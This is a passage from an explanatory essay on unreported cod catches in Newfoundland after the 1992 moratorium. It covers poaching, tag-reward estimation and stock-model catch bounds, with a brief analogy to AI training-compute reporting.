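Later rules gave people fishing for food a reason to discard cod as well. Because the daily limit is five fish regardless of size, a person can take home more meat by throwing back the small ones, a practice called high-grading. Fishery officers who sample recreational catches have seen signs of it in the past, but Regular and colleagues write that it is hard to tell whether it continues. Discards from this fishery are still unmeasured, and high-grading in the commercial fishery cannot be estimated from the historical statistics.

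The winter flounder fishery of 2004 is the clearest example of crews targeting cod and landing it as bycatch, and most of that cod was probably recorded. Bycatch rules could also make crews stop fishing. In May 2002 Fishery Products International, a Newfoundland company, ended its yellowtail flounder season five weeks early because its boats were catching too much American plaice, which was under a moratorium. The company made the decision jointly with the fishers' union and the fisheries department, and it affected about 10 vessels, 100 crew members and 600 plant workers. The company had a strong financial reason to understate its plaice catch, but the catch it acknowledged was large enough to end its season.

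### Dockside monitors and observers at sea

Under Canada's dockside monitoring programme, someone other than the crew verifies the weight of the fish as they come off the boat. This guards against honest error as well as fraud. When officials compared weights judged by eye with confirmed weights, they found a bias in the estimates. Regular and colleagues date the programme to the 1990s, although they also treat the years from 1992 to 2005 as including a period without it. From 2006, the stewardship fishery used a redesigned version with several tiers of monitoring.

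A dockside monitor can verify what a crew lands but cannot see what it threw overboard or where it fished. An observer on the boat can see both, so dockside monitoring could not make up for the low observer coverage of small shrimp boats. Neither check was designed for someone who jigs a few cod from a small boat and takes them home.

### Poaching and the reasons people complied

Nobody has measured the poaching that followed the end of unrestricted food fishing, but fieldwork from the period describes who poached and what their neighbours thought of it.

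*Food, Money and Morals* (Gezelius, 2004) describes a village of 350 people on Newfoundland's east coast under the pseudonym Little Spruce Harbour. Gezelius spent two months there in the spring of 1998, nearly six years after the closure. Cod were fairly plentiful nearby, so people could poach. Officers enforced the ban strictly, and even someone fishing for supper risked a fine.

The villagers supported the closure of the commercial fishery and condemned anyone who poached cod for money. During the fieldwork, police arrested a group of men from the surrounding area whom they suspected of having poached commercially for years. The villagers already knew about the men and kept their distance, and some compared them to the mafia. Many feared violence if they informed, and they wanted the authorities to watch such poachers more closely. A substantial illegal catch could evidently stay out of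 the statistics even when local people knew about it.

The same villagers saw nothing wrong with poaching for food. People did it fairly openly, and when boats tied up together to fish for squid, crews sometimes gave each other illegally caught cod. Villagers were furious when people were arrested for it. One man illustrated what he saw as the cruelty of the government's ban by telling Gezelius about two fishermen who had gone out at night to avoid being caught. Their overloaded boat capsized, and one of them drowned after swimming the wrong way in the dark.

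A single household fishing for food could not harm the stock, and everyone agreed that such fishing was harmless, but the combined catch could be large. In 1996, people fishing for food landed well over half of the year's recorded cod in two legal weekends. If even a fraction of them also fished on closed days, the unrecorded catch could have been significant compared with the small official totals of the mid-1990s.

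*Toward a Theory of Compliance in State Regulated Livelihoods* lists three motives for complying with fishing rules: fear of punishment, moral support for what the law requires, and belief in the authority of those who made it. In Little Spruce Harbour, moral support for the law held back commercial poaching, and gossip and exclusion reinforced that support. These pressures did not restrain food fishing, so the authorities had to rely mainly on the threat of a fine.

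The study covers one village in one season, and people may exaggerate their own respect for the law. Gezelius found many of his informants by following conversations from one person to the next. This is a good way to learn a community's rules, but it cannot measure how often people break them. However, fishers from other parts of Newfoundland and enforcement staff confirmed that people across the province distinguished poaching for food from poaching for money.

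Need mattered too, as Gezelius had found in a Norwegian fishing village the previous autumn. The authorities there had closed the fishery for saithe, a relative of cod, but a few crews that had had a poor season kept fishing. They hid the illegal part of their catch by falsifying purchase slips, which both the fisher and the buyer must sign. Their neighbours were uneasy but did not punish them. But a successful skipper who sold fish on the black market for extra profit faced so much gossip that he stopped.

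Few people in Little Spruce Harbour could claim that kind of need, because government payments largely replaced their lost income from cod. But when the government planned to end the payments, fishers threatened to go back to commercial cod fishing. The dispute ended after the government offered new financial support and reopened a small part of the fishery. Good crab prices also helped.

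## How scientists estimated the catch that nobody reported

Nobody has to report the recreational catch (the catch of the food fishery), but a tagging programme has let scientists estimate it since 1997. They have no such measurement for discards, misreporting and poaching, so they have had to judge how far the true catch might exceed the reported landings and build that range into their model of the stock.

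### Tags with two rewards

*Harvest rates and movements of cod (Gadus morhua) in NAFO Divs. 3KL* (Brattey 2013) describes how technicians catch cod, mostly with baited handlines or pots, measure them, insert a numbered tag at the base of the first dorsal fin and let them go. Each tag shows a return address and the reward amount. Standard tags are yellow and were worth $10 until 2023, when the fisheries department raised the reward to $25. High-reward tags are pink and worth $100. In recent years one tag in five has been pink.

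Many people who find a yellow tag never send it in, and the pink tags make it possible to work out how many. Pollock, Hoenig and colleagues (2002), in *Tag Reporting Rate Estimation*, set out the reasoning. Fish with yellow tags and fish with pink tags live in the same water and die at the same rate, so fishers should catch the same fraction of each. If $100 is enough to bring in every pink tag, any shortfall in yellow tags comes from people not reporting them. The tag reporting rate, written λ, is therefore

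λ = (yellow returned ÷ yellow released) ÷ (pink returned ÷ pink released)

Suppose technicians release 1,000 pink tags and 4,000 yellow ones. Commercial crews send back 50 pink tags (5%) and 170 yellow ones (4.25%), so their reporting rate is 4.25 ÷ 5, or 0.85. Recreational fishers send back 25 pink tags (2.5%) and 46 yellow ones (1.15%), so their rate is 0.46.

These invented counts match two real reporting rates. Regular and colleagues estimate that commercial crews reported 85% of the standard tags they caught in 2001, the highest rate in the series, but only 46% on average from 2019 to 2023. They estimate a single rate for recreational fishers over the whole period, also 46%.

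### From returned tags to tonnes of fish

Once the scientists know the reporting rate, they can estimate how many tagged fish each group really caught. They count the pink tags as they stand and scale up the yellow ones:

R = N(high) + N(low) ÷ λ

N(high) and N(low) are the numbers of high-reward and low-reward tags returned, and R is the corrected total. The scientists then assume that a tonne of cod contains as many tagged fish in one fishery as in the other. Since they have a figure for commercial landings, they can calculate the recreational catch:

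recreational catch = commercial catch × R(recreational) ÷ R(commercial)

If commercial crews landed 6,000 tonnes in the invented example, the calculation runs as follows.

| | Commercial | Recreational |
|---|---|---|
| Pink tags returned | 50 | 25 |
| Yellow tags returned | 170 | 46 |
| Reporting rate | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Yellow tags caught | 170 ÷ 0.85 = 200 | 46 ÷ 0.46 = 100 |
| All tags caught (R) | 250 | 125 |
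| Catch | 6,000 t (reported) | 6,000 × 125 ÷ 250 = 3,000 t |

Without the correction, the scientists would compare 71 returned tags with 220 and estimate about 1,900 tonnes, missing more than a third of the recreational catch. The correction is large because the two groups report tags at such different rates. If both reported 46% of their yellow tags, as the department estimates for recent years, the missing tags would cancel out and the raw counts would give nearly the right answer.

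Regular and colleagues repeat the calculation 1,000 times for each year, randomly varying the reporting rates and tag counts, to see how much chance could affect the result. From 1997 to 2006 the recreational catch averaged about 630 tonnes a year. Since 2007 it has ranged from 700 to 3,900 tonnes and averaged 2,300. The estimate for 2023 is 2,200 tonnes, give or take 630, which would add about 17% to that year's reported landings of 12,998 tonnes.

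The 2023 figure depends on few tagged fish. People returned 69 tags from the stock that year, compared with 1,073 in 2001, although late returns may raise the count a little. Technicians had tagged fewer cod from 2017 to 2020, and the falling reporting rate reduced the number of returns further.

The tag results can also differ widely from the figures officials obtained by other means. For 2012, Brattey estimated reporting rates of 71% for commercial crews and 49% for recreational fishers. After correction for these rates, the number of recreational tags was 73% of the commercial number. Commercial landings were about 3,300 tonnes, so the ratio formula implies a recreational catch of roughly 2,400 tonnes, compared with the department's estimate of 433 tonnes. Brattey suggested more cautiously that total landings in those years might be between 3,500 and 5,000 tonnes, which would limit the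 2012 recreational catch to about 1,700 tonnes. Half of the tag-based figure would still be nearly three times the department's estimate.

### Which way the errors run

The method depends on several assumptions, and most of the likely failures would make the recreational estimate too low.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Effect on the recreational estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People return every pink tag | Recreational fishers keep more of theirs than commercial crews do | Too low |
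| Both groups fish where the tagged cod are | Technicians tag mainly where commercial fishing is heavy and recreational fishing light | Too low |
| Both groups have the same chance to catch tagged cod during the season | Technicians tag in August, when recreational fishing is tailing off and the stewardship fishery has not opened | Too low |
| Both groups catch the same share of small fish | Recreational fishers catch more cod under 45 cm, which are too small to tag | Too low |
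| A tagged fish represents the same weight in both catches | Recreational fishers' cod are lighter on average | Too high |
| Commercial landings are correct | Crews land more than they report | Too low |

Technicians could also make the opposite mistakes about place and timing, which would raise the estimate. Fish size is a concern because the two groups use different gear. Commercial gillnets mostly catch cod between 60 and 80 centimetres long, while handlines catch a wider range, although handline fishers tend to move elsewhere after catching a few small fish.

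The assumption that people return every pink high-reward tag is hard to verify. Pollock and colleagues cite research on mallard ducks in which, in 1990, it took a reward of US$100 to get every high-reward tag returned. A hundred Canadian dollars was worth less than that when the cod programme began, and inflation has reduced its value since. In simulations by Pollock and colleagues, when people returned only 90% of high-reward tags, the estimated reporting rate for standard tags was about 11% too high and the estimated share of fish caught was about 10% too low. When people returned 80%, the errors were 25% and 20%.

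The error cancels in the ratio formula if both groups hold back the same share of pink tags, but not if only one group does. Suppose the recreational fishers in the invented example had kept a fifth of their pink tags, returning 20 instead of 25. Their reporting rate would appear to be 0.575, their corrected total would fall from 125 to 100, and the estimated catch would fall from 3,000 tonnes to 2,400.

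Pollock and colleagues describe another way to find the reporting rate, using observers on some of the boats. If observed boats take 10% of the catch and their observers find 20 tags, the other boats should have caught about 180. If those boats return 108, their reporting rate is 0.6. The method works only if observers sail on a random selection of boats and scientists know accurately how much of the catch each part of the fleet took.

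The ratio formula depends on catch records in the same way, because it multiplies the reported commercial catch. If commercial crews fail to report a tenth of their landings, the recreational estimate will also be a tenth too low, and the tag counts would not reveal the error. The method also cannot detect poachers who are too cautious to send in even a pink tag. It uses trusted records to estimate the catch of people who keep none, so it is of little use where those records are in doubt.

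### Measuring the harvest rate

Scientists can measure fishing without landings figures by estimating the share of tagged fish that people caught. This harvest rate needs more corrections. Brattey assumes that handling kills 3% of cod tagged in shallow water between November and June, and 22% of those tagged between July and October, when the surface water is warmer. To measure tag loss, technicians put two tags on some fish and recorded how often one was missing at recapture. Cod lose about 22% of single tags in the first year and less than 5% a year after that.

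The corrections can more than double the estimated harvest rate. Suppose technicians tag 1,000 cod in August, and over the next year people return 30 tags, which is 65% of the tags on the fish they catch. The raw harvest rate is 3%. But about 780 fish survive the handling, about 608 of those keep their tags, and fishers catch about 46 of them. That makes the harvest rate 7.6%, and counting natural deaths raises it slightly. Using real data, Brattey estimated that people caught between 2% and 6% of the available cod each year from 2010 to 2012. Those figures include undeclared fish, provided that the people who caught them returned tags as often as other fishers did.

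The method is weakest for the years around the closure. Technicians had tagged cod since 1954, but they did not use high-reward tags until 1997. Cadigan (2016), in *Updates to a Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) State-Space Integrated Assessment Model*, explains that for the earlier releases, nobody can separate tags that fishers kept from tags that fell off or fish that died of handling. The number of returns is therefore a poor guide to how many cod people caught. Only how fast returns decline from year to year is informative, and that reflects deaths from all causes together. There is no tag-based estimate of the unreported catch in 1993, so scientists had to allow for it in another way.

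### A stock model with an uncertain catch

Many assessments estimate the past size of a fish stock by working backwards from the catch. If scientists know how many fish of each age the fleets landed, they can calculate how many must have been in the sea. Any error in the landings figures therefore causes an error in the stock estimate. Northern cod had no catch record reliable enough for this method, and before 2016 the department based its assessments mainly on research trawl surveys.

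Noel Cadigan, a fisheries scientist at Memorial University in Newfoundland, designed an alternative, the Northern cod assessment model (NCAM). He presented it in *A state-space stock assessment model for northern cod, including under-reported catches* (2016) as a way to estimate deaths from fishing and deaths from natural causes separately while allowing for biased catch totals. The department has used versions of it since 2016.

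The model follows each age group from year to year. If N fish are alive at the start of a year, N × e^-(F+M) are alive at the end, where F is fishing mortality and M is natural mortality. The number caught is the number that died multiplied by fishing's share of the deaths:

C = N × (1 − e^-(F+M)) × F ÷ (F + M)

With 1,000 fish, a fishing death rate (F) of 0.1 and a natural death rate (M) of 0.4, about 393 fish die during the year. Fishing causes a fifth of those deaths, so the catch is about 79 fish. A computer searches for the numbers of fish and the death rates that best match all the evidence. Trawl surveys indicate how quickly each age group shrinks, which gives F and M combined. Tags indicate how much of that total is due to fishing. Reported landings help estimate the overall size of the stock.

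Regular, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model*, describe how the department turned NCAM into the current version, xteNCAM. The new version starts in 1954 instead of 1983 and adds old tagging data and surveys of young cod. In earlier versions, scientists set a spike in natural deaths from 1991 to 1994 by hand. xteNCAM estimates one baseline rate of natural deaths and links changes in it to the supply of capelin, a small fish that cod eat. This change matters for the dispute over what killed the cod, but both versions treat the catch the same way.

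They do so with catch bounds, a lower and an upper limit for the true catch, set as multiples of reported landings. Between the limits the computer can choose almost any total that suits the other evidence. Outside them, it applies a penalty:

score = Φ(ln(U ÷ C) ÷ 0.075) − Φ(ln(L ÷ C) ÷ 0.075)

C is now the model's total catch by weight, L and U are the lower and upper bounds, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. The score is close to 1 in the middle of the range and about 0.5 at either edge. It falls to roughly 0.1 when the catch is 10% above the upper bound, and to less than 0.01 at 20% above. The 0.075 controls how steeply the penalty rises. Regular and colleagues fixed it at a small value because, they write, it cannot be determined from the data.

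### Who set the bounds

Regular and colleagues list the bounds and the reasons for them.

| Years | Lower bound | Upper bound | Reason for the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954–1977 | 1.1 × landings | 2 × landings | Catches were high and may have had few limits |
| 1978–1991 | 1.1 × landings | 1.5 × landings | Discards and foreign misreporting |
| 1992–2005 | 1.1 × landings | 2 × landings | No dockside monitoring for part of the period, and a more variable catch |
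| 2006–2023 | 1.1 × landings | Up to 1.573 × landings | Discards, misreporting and recreational catch |

The upper bound of 1.573 is the product of three factors, 1.1 × 1.3 × 1.1. The first 1.1 is a minimum allowance for discards, misreporting and errors in judging weight by eye. The 1.3 covers recreational catches, which tag returns suggested averaged about 30% of reported commercial landings. The last 1.1 covers remaining problems, such as that tag returns measure the number of fish and not their weight, and reflects a view that too wide a range is better than too narrow a one. The scientists reduce the upper bound when the landings already include a recreational estimate, as in 2012, when it was 1.397.

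Participants at two of the department's assessment meetings, in 2016 and October 2023, agreed on these numbers in discussions that included people with a stake in the fishery. The department's report calls the lower bound "arbitrary" but adds that 10% seemed reasonable given the potential for discards and misreporting. In his 2016 version, Cadigan set the bounds at 1 to 1.5 times landings up to 1992 and 1 to 2 times landings afterwards. He described them as "subjective and perhaps not too realistic", because recent landings were known to leave out the recreational catch.

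The current bounds do not always agree with the tag results. In one year between 2007 and 2015, the ratio of recreational to commercial tags reached 0.85. Taken at face value, that puts the true catch at about 1.85 times reported landings, above the upper bound of 1.573, even without counting discarded fish. Regular and colleagues still consider the bounds wide enough so far, perhaps because estimates for single years are noisy.

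The discrepancy for 2023 is in the opposite direction. The model's estimate of the total catch is 13,517 tonnes, only 4% above reported landings and nearly 800 tonnes below the lower bound. A smaller catch evidently fit the other data well enough to outweigh the penalty for going below the bound. The other official estimate, which adds the tag-based recreational estimate to the landings, is about 15,200 tonnes, or about 1,700 tonnes higher.

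Cadigan tested how much the choice of bounds matters by raising them to between 1.5 and 3 times landings. The estimated size of the stock changed, but the estimated death rates changed much less. That makes sense because if the catch and the stock are both twice as large as people thought, fishers are still taking the same share. But because he used the same multiples for every year, the test does not show how the estimates would change if the unreported share had suddenly risen, as Hutchings and Ferguson believe it did inshore in the years before the closure.

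### What the bounds allow for 1993

Reported landings in 1993, the first full year of the moratorium, were 11,392 tonnes. Multiplying by 1.1 and by 2 gives a range of about 12,500 to 22,800 tonnes, so the model allows for between 1,100 and 11,400 tonnes of missing catch. This range reflects the scientists' uncertainty. It is not evidence that people hid fish, because the people at the meetings chose to set the lower bound above the reported figure in every year.

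A range set as a multiple of landings also narrows as landings fall. In 1994 reported landings were 1,314 tonnes, so the bounds allow for at most another 1,314 tonnes of missing catch, down from 11,392 the year before. But food fishing on closed days went uncounted from that year on, so the unreported share of the catch could easily have risen while the model's allowance for unreported catch fell by almost nine-tenths. The same approach would fail completely for AI companies under a full halt on training, because if a company declares no training compute, any multiple of its declaration is zero.

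## Whether unreported fishing kept the cod from recovering

The argument's second premise is that fishing after July 1992 defeated the purpose of the closure. The evidence differs for two periods. People who caught cod in the first two years were fishing a stock that was already collapsing and continued to collapse until about 1994. From 1995 the stock was very small and hardly grew for a decade. The cause of the deaths in the first period may not be what kept the stock from growing in the second.

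### The missing fish of 1991 to 1994

Every autumn the fisheries department's research ships trawl at randomly chosen places on the offshore grounds, and scientists scale up the catches to produce an index of the weight of cod there. Regular and colleagues give the index as 1.15 million tonnes for 1990, 734,000 for 1991, 174,000 for 1992, 44,000 for 1993 and just under 10,000 for 1994. Reported landings from 1991 to 1994 totalled about 226,000 tonnes, a fifth of the fall in the index.

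Peter Shelton and George Lilly, two of the department's scientists, tried in 2000 to account for the rest. Lilly and Murphy describe three possible explanations. The surveys might have overestimated the stock for several years, so that the real decline was slower than it looked. Crews might have caught large numbers of cod and either landed them secretly or thrown them back. Or the fish might have died of natural causes.

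Survey error is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a second method, sonar, also showed a collapse. Sonar surveys of the channel between Funk Island Bank and the Grand Bank indicated about 450,000 tonnes of cod in the spring of 1990, less than 25,000 in 1993 and less than 5,000 in 1994. However, the channel is only one part of the cod's range, and cod can leave it.

Shelton and Lilly showed that a stock model would fit the trawl surveys if they added enough unreported catch, an amount Lilly and Murphy called "tremendous". The survey index fell by 560,000 tonnes between the autumns of 1991 and 1992, while reported landings for 1992 were 41,000 tonnes. If the index measured real tonnes, hidden catches would have had to reach about 520,000 tonnes in a year, nearly twice what all the fleets landed in 1988. The true gap may be smaller, since the trawl may catch more cod than scientists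 assume. Even so, it is hard to identify boats that could have taken so much in a year when trawler crews were struggling to find fish. Lilly and Murphy add that the model would have fitted about as well if the missing fish had died naturally, so the fit cannot be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

### The department's case for natural deaths

The department's current stock model attributes most of the loss to natural mortality (M). For cod aged five and over, it estimates that M rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992 to 1994, then fell to roughly 0.35 for 1995 to 1999. Without fishing, about 67% of the fish survive a year at a rate of 0.4, and about 8% at a rate of 2.5. Fishing mortality (F) exceeded M for most of the 1950s to the 1980s, but M has been higher since the collapse. F has stayed below 0.05 since 2004, so people have caught less than 5% of these fish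 a year.

The department's main explanation for the deaths is hunger. Capelin, the small fish that cod depend on, collapsed in 1991, shortly before the cod did. In a companion study to the model, Regular and colleagues let the supply of capelin influence the death rate:

M = m × (capelin ÷ cod)^β × e^δ

The baseline rate is m, and the ratio is capelin, as measured by a spring sonar survey, divided by cod, as measured by the previous autumn's trawl survey. The exponent β is negative, so the death rate rises when there is less capelin for each cod. For illustration, if β were −0.3 and m were 0.3, cutting the ratio from 1 to a quarter would raise M from 0.30 to about 0.45. The last term, δ, covers every change in the death rate that capelin does not explain.

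Capelin accounts for only some of the spike in the early 1990s, so δ must account for much of it. That term isn't tied to any biological mechanism, so it could reflect cold water, disease or unreported catches.

The cod's bodies provide better evidence of starvation. Scientists weigh gutted fish and estimate how many are so thin for their length that they would probably die. For cod aged five and over, this index rose in the early 1990s to about five times its 1989 level. Secret fishing would not make the surviving cod thinner, and if anything would leave them more to eat. But nobody knows exactly how thin a cod must be before it dies, so the index can show that starvation increased, but not how many fish it killed.

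Seals are a more plausible explanation for the slow recovery than for the collapse. Harp seal numbers peaked in the mid-1990s. Scientists have collected more than 5,000 cod ear bones from seal stomachs, mostly from young cod and none from fish older than seven. Regular and colleagues compared versions of the model using the Akaike information criterion, a standard score that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. Adding capelin improved the score by about 8 points, adding seals by 19 and adding both by 32. Statisticians usually regard a difference of 10 as strong evidence. The effect of seals was strongest on cod up to three years old.

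Seals may therefore have reduced the number of cod that grew up after the collapse, but they can hardly have killed most of the adults. The calculation also assumes that seals keep hunting cod when cod are scarce, although they may switch to other prey. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) concluded that seals were probably not a major influence on the total weight of the stock. This is compatible with heavy losses among young fish because they weigh very little.

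### The case for fishing

Other scientists have blamed fishing for the collapse. Regular and colleagues cite several works as arguing that it "can largely be attributed to illegal fishing": a 1995 chapter by Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers, two tagging studies that Myers published with other colleagues in 1996 and 1997, Shelton and Lilly's work from 2000, and a 2019 article by George Rose and Carl Walters, subtitled "A second opinion".

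That description is too narrow. Shelton and Lilly considered discarded fish as well as secret landings, and they treated natural death as a possible alternative explanation. Judging by its title, Hutchings and Myers's chapter is a history of exploitation, harvesting, technology and management. One of the tagging studies estimates how heavily people had fished inshore cod since 1948, and most of that fishing was legal.

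The case that legal overfishing depleted the cod is strong, and it doesn't depend on anyone having hidden catches. The department's own model supports much of it. For most of three decades, fishing killed more adult cod than natural causes did, and in the 1980s managers set quotas for a stock they had overestimated. By 1991 the fleets were fishing a population with few old fish left.

The evidence for a large unreported catch is more circumstantial. Cod spawned in 1986 and 1987 looked fairly numerous when young, then vanished from the surveys and added little to the spawning stock. In 1991, at four and five years old, they made up about 60% of the number of cod landed. Crews had a reason to throw back small cod whenever buyers paid more for large ones. Large-scale discarding would help to explain why these fish disappeared, but so would a severe food shortage.

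The two sides are partly arguing over the same tag returns. The 1996 and 1997 studies used returns from cod tagged before 1997, and the department has since built those returns into its model. According to Regular and colleagues, they are the main reason the model attributes so many deaths to natural causes.

### How a hidden catch can look like natural death

Suppose 1,000 tagged cod are alive at the start of a year and 100 at the end. Licensed crews catch 50 of them and send in 30 of the tags. Poachers catch another 250 and throw all the tags away. Scientists who know that licensed crews return 60% of their tags will correctly calculate that those crews caught 50 tagged fish. If the scientists don't know about the poachers, they will attribute the other 850 deaths to natural causes.

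| | What the scientists estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fish caught | 50 | 300 |
| Natural deaths | 850 | 600 |
| Fishing mortality (F) | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Natural mortality (M) | 2.17 | 1.54 |

The total death rate is right in both columns because the scientists know how many fish are left, and only the split between fishing and natural deaths is wrong. A trawl survey cannot correct the split because it cannot show whether the missing cod were caught or starved.

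The real returns around the closure were very low. Technicians released 15,353 tagged cod in 1991 and 8,603 in 1992. People sent in 1,786 tags in 1991, 269 in 1992, 41 in 1993 and 10 in 1994. Those numbers are unsurprising if the catch was as small as the landings suggest, but people fishing illegally would also have had a reason not to send tags to the government.

Tag returns fell faster than landings, from about ten tags per thousand tonnes in 1991 to fewer than four in 1993. More people may have kept the tags they found, but most of the 1993 catch came from people fishing for food close to shore, who may have come across fewer tagged fish. Regular and colleagues accept that unreported catches by Canadian or foreign crews could account for part of the spike in natural mortality, especially if those crews kept the tags.

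They also write that the model can attribute the disappearance to either fishing or natural causes. But the catch bounds heavily penalize any total much above twice the reported landings, which for 1992 means about 82,000 tonnes. The model can still produce a high fishing rate by estimating a smaller stock, but the bounds make a hidden catch of several hundred thousand tonnes much less likely than famine from the start. The people who set the bounds had in effect ruled out very large hidden catches beforehand. They may well have been right, but the model's result is not independent evidence that they were.

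Tagging data can strongly affect estimates of the cod stock. Reported catches rose from 13,083 tonnes in 2023 to 28,245 in 2025, but tag returns did not rise with them as they should have, so the tags implied a lower fishing rate than the landings and surveys did. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) left out all the tagging data from 2020 onwards, which sharply changed its estimates for recent years.

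| Estimate for 2022 | 2025 assessment, with recent tags | 2026 assessment, without them |
|---|---|---|
| Spawning stock | 541,000 t | 284,000 t |
| Fishing mortality (F) | 0.014 | 0.03 |
| Natural mortality (M) | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The later assessment also used another year of survey and catch data, so the tags may not account for the whole difference. But the estimated stock fell by almost half, the estimated fishing rate doubled, and the stated margins of error for the two stock estimates do not overlap. Nobody yet knows why the returns were so low. People may have become less willing to report tags, or technicians may have tagged too few cod in the north, where numbers seem to be growing. The department has also stopped publishing tag-based estimates of the recreational catch for 2020 onwards, which casts doubt on its earlier figure of 2,200 tonnes for 2023.

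Scientists noticed this problem because the tag data did not match landings they trusted. They cannot make the same check for 1992 to 1994, because the landings for those years are in dispute.

### Small catches from a small stock

A simpler way to judge whether the recorded catches mattered is to divide them by the survey index. The table shows the result using the same year's autumn survey and, separately, the previous year's. It includes 1988 for comparison.

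| Year | Reported landings (t) | Autumn index (t) | Landings ÷ same year's index | Landings ÷ previous year's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 268,677 | 1,038,216 | 26% | 25% |
| 1991 | 172,012 | 733,822 | 23% | 15% |
| 1992 | 40,956 | 173,799 | 24% | 6% |
| 1993 | 11,392 | 43,950 | 26% | 7% |
| 1994 | 1,314 | 9,808 | 13% | 3% |

Based on each year's index, people caught as large a share of the stock in 1993, under the closure, as the whole commercial fleet had in 1988, even though landings were only 4% of the 1988 total. A catch that was small compared with the old fishery's could therefore have seriously reduced the remaining stock, and any unreported fish would make the share larger.

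The calculation proves little, however, because the index is not a count, and 26% of the index may be a much larger or smaller percentage of the fish. The survey also covers only the offshore grounds, while most of the 1993 catch came from inshore. In the spring of 1995, scientists found about 10,000 tonnes of cod in Smith Sound, nearly as much as the index for the entire offshore area that autumn. If many cod were already living inshore in 1993, the food fishery was catching fish that the survey missed.

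The timing of the survey matters even more. It takes place in autumn, after most of the year's fishing and most of the year's fish deaths, so when a stock is collapsing, dividing the catch by that year's index makes the catch look too large. The 1993 landings were 26% of that autumn's index but 7% of the previous autumn's. The 7% figure is too low, because many of the fish counted in the earlier survey had probably died before anyone could catch them.

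Fishing reduces the number of survivors even when natural deaths far outnumber catches. At a natural death rate of 2.5, about 82 of every 1,000 cod survive a year. Adding a fishing rate of 0.3, which by itself would remove 26% of the fish, leaves about 61. Natural causes account for nearly all the deaths in both cases, but fishing leaves a quarter fewer fish to rebuild the stock. With a fishing rate of 0.07, about 77 survive. The recorded catch of 1993 may therefore have done real harm to the remaining cod, though the data cannot show how much.

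### The inshore fishery of 1998 to 2002

The clearest sign that fishing set back a recovery comes from the small commercial fishery that the government opened in 1998. By then the offshore grounds were nearly empty, and most of the remaining adult cod lived in the bays. Lilly and Murphy report an analysis that estimated the spawning stock of these inshore fish at 26,000 tonnes in 1995 and 41,000 in 1998. By the start of 2003, after five seasons and about 29,700 tonnes of landings, the spawning stock was below 15,000 tonnes.

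Crews noticed the decline as well. In 1998 they had good catches along much of the coast, from the Baie Verte Peninsula to St. Mary's Bay. By 2002 catch rates remained high only in southern Bonavista Bay and northern Trinity Bay.

Tag returns allow a rough estimate of the share they were taking.

| Year | Inshore cod available to the fishery (t) | Reported landings (t) | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
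| 1999 | 43,000 | 8,526 | 20% |
| 2000 | 47,000 | 5,430 | 12% |
| 2001 | 59,000 | 6,969 | 12% |
| 2002 | 24,000 | 4,249 | 18% |

The estimate for 2001 may be too high, because scientists had trouble finding cod to tag in the northern bays. In 1999 and 2002 the share was above the 16% that managers had aimed for in the 1980s, when the stock was many times larger.

Fishing was only one cause of the decline. Few young cod were joining the adult stock, because the fish spawned after 1992 were scarce. Tagged fish were also disappearing faster than the catch could explain, so the analysis used a natural death rate of 0.5, which would kill 39% of the fish in a year without any fishing. At that rate, a fishery taking 15% of the stock would cause about 30% of deaths. Some of the missing fish may have swum elsewhere or been caught by people who kept the tags, in which case 0.5 is too high.

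Three deaths in ten is a heavy loss for so small a population, and the government had licensed most of the fishing responsible. The landings appeared in the official statistics, so better reporting could not have prevented the damage.

### Growth since 2005

After the second closure, in 2003, the stock began to grow. Regular and colleagues estimate that the spawning stock rose from 26,000 tonnes in 2005 to 451,000 in 2017, an average increase of about 27% a year. The 2026 assessment lowered the figures for some later years but still shows strong growth from 2010 to 2016.

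Crews landed about 36,500 tonnes between 2006 and 2015, and people fishing for food took perhaps another 2,300 tonnes in a typical year, much of it missing from the statistics. Although nobody had capped these catches, they did not stop the number of spawning fish from increasing seventeenfold.

Unreported fishing probably slowed the stock's growth somewhat. If fishing mortality had been 0.05 in each of the twelve years, the top of the department's range, ending all fishing would have left the stock about 80% larger by 2017. If 40% of that catch was unrecorded, ending only the unrecorded fishing would have left the stock about a quarter larger. Both figures assume enough food for the extra cod, which is doubtful because the stock stopped growing after 2016, when capelin were scarce. In 2024 the department found that the stock had less than a 50% chance of growing over the next three years,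 even with no fishing.

A hidden catch also matters more when the stock is small. A thousand tonnes of unreported adult cod would have been about 4% of the spawning stock in 2005 but only 0.2% in 2017. Poaching on the same scale could therefore have been far more harmful in the mid-1990s, but nobody has measured the poaching in those years.

Growth has since resumed. The 2026 assessment estimates that the spawning stock grew 60%, from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026, while reported catches rose sharply. Capelin were close to their highest level since the collapse, and estimated natural mortality had fallen to about half its average since 1995. This is what we would expect if the department's explanation is right, although the 2025 survey had gaps and the model has just had a large revision.

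The assessment places the stock in the "healthy" zone, with a 70% probability that it is above the threshold. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) announced that the stock was in this zone for the first time since 1992 and that the total allowable catch would rise from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes. Oceans North (2026) objected that the new quota came only a month after the government had extended the recreational fishery to seven days a week. Fishing at this scale again affects the stock's outlook. The department estimates a 21% chance that the stock will decline by 2029 with no catch, and a 36% chance with a yearly catch of about 43,000 tonnes.

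Critics deny that the cod have recovered at all. A fact sheet, *Moving the Benchmark Won't Rebuild Northern Cod*, points out that the stock would still be in the critical zone under the old limit of about 790,000 tonnes. The 2026 assessment implies a limit of about 238,000 tonnes. The department acknowledges that the stock's official status has tended to improve by more than the weight of fish alone would justify. The critics have a good case against calling the stock "healthy", but the dispute is about where to set the thresholds. Even by their figures, the tonnage of spawning cod is about twenty times what it was in 2005.

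### Whether "undermined" is the right word

Unreported fishing could have undermined the closure only if the hidden catch was large compared with the surviving stock and the stock could have grown without that catch. In the first two years, the stock probably could not have grown. If natural mortality was anywhere near 2.5, there would have been fewer cod in 1994 than in 1992 even with full compliance, and Crosbie's two-year closure could not have worked.

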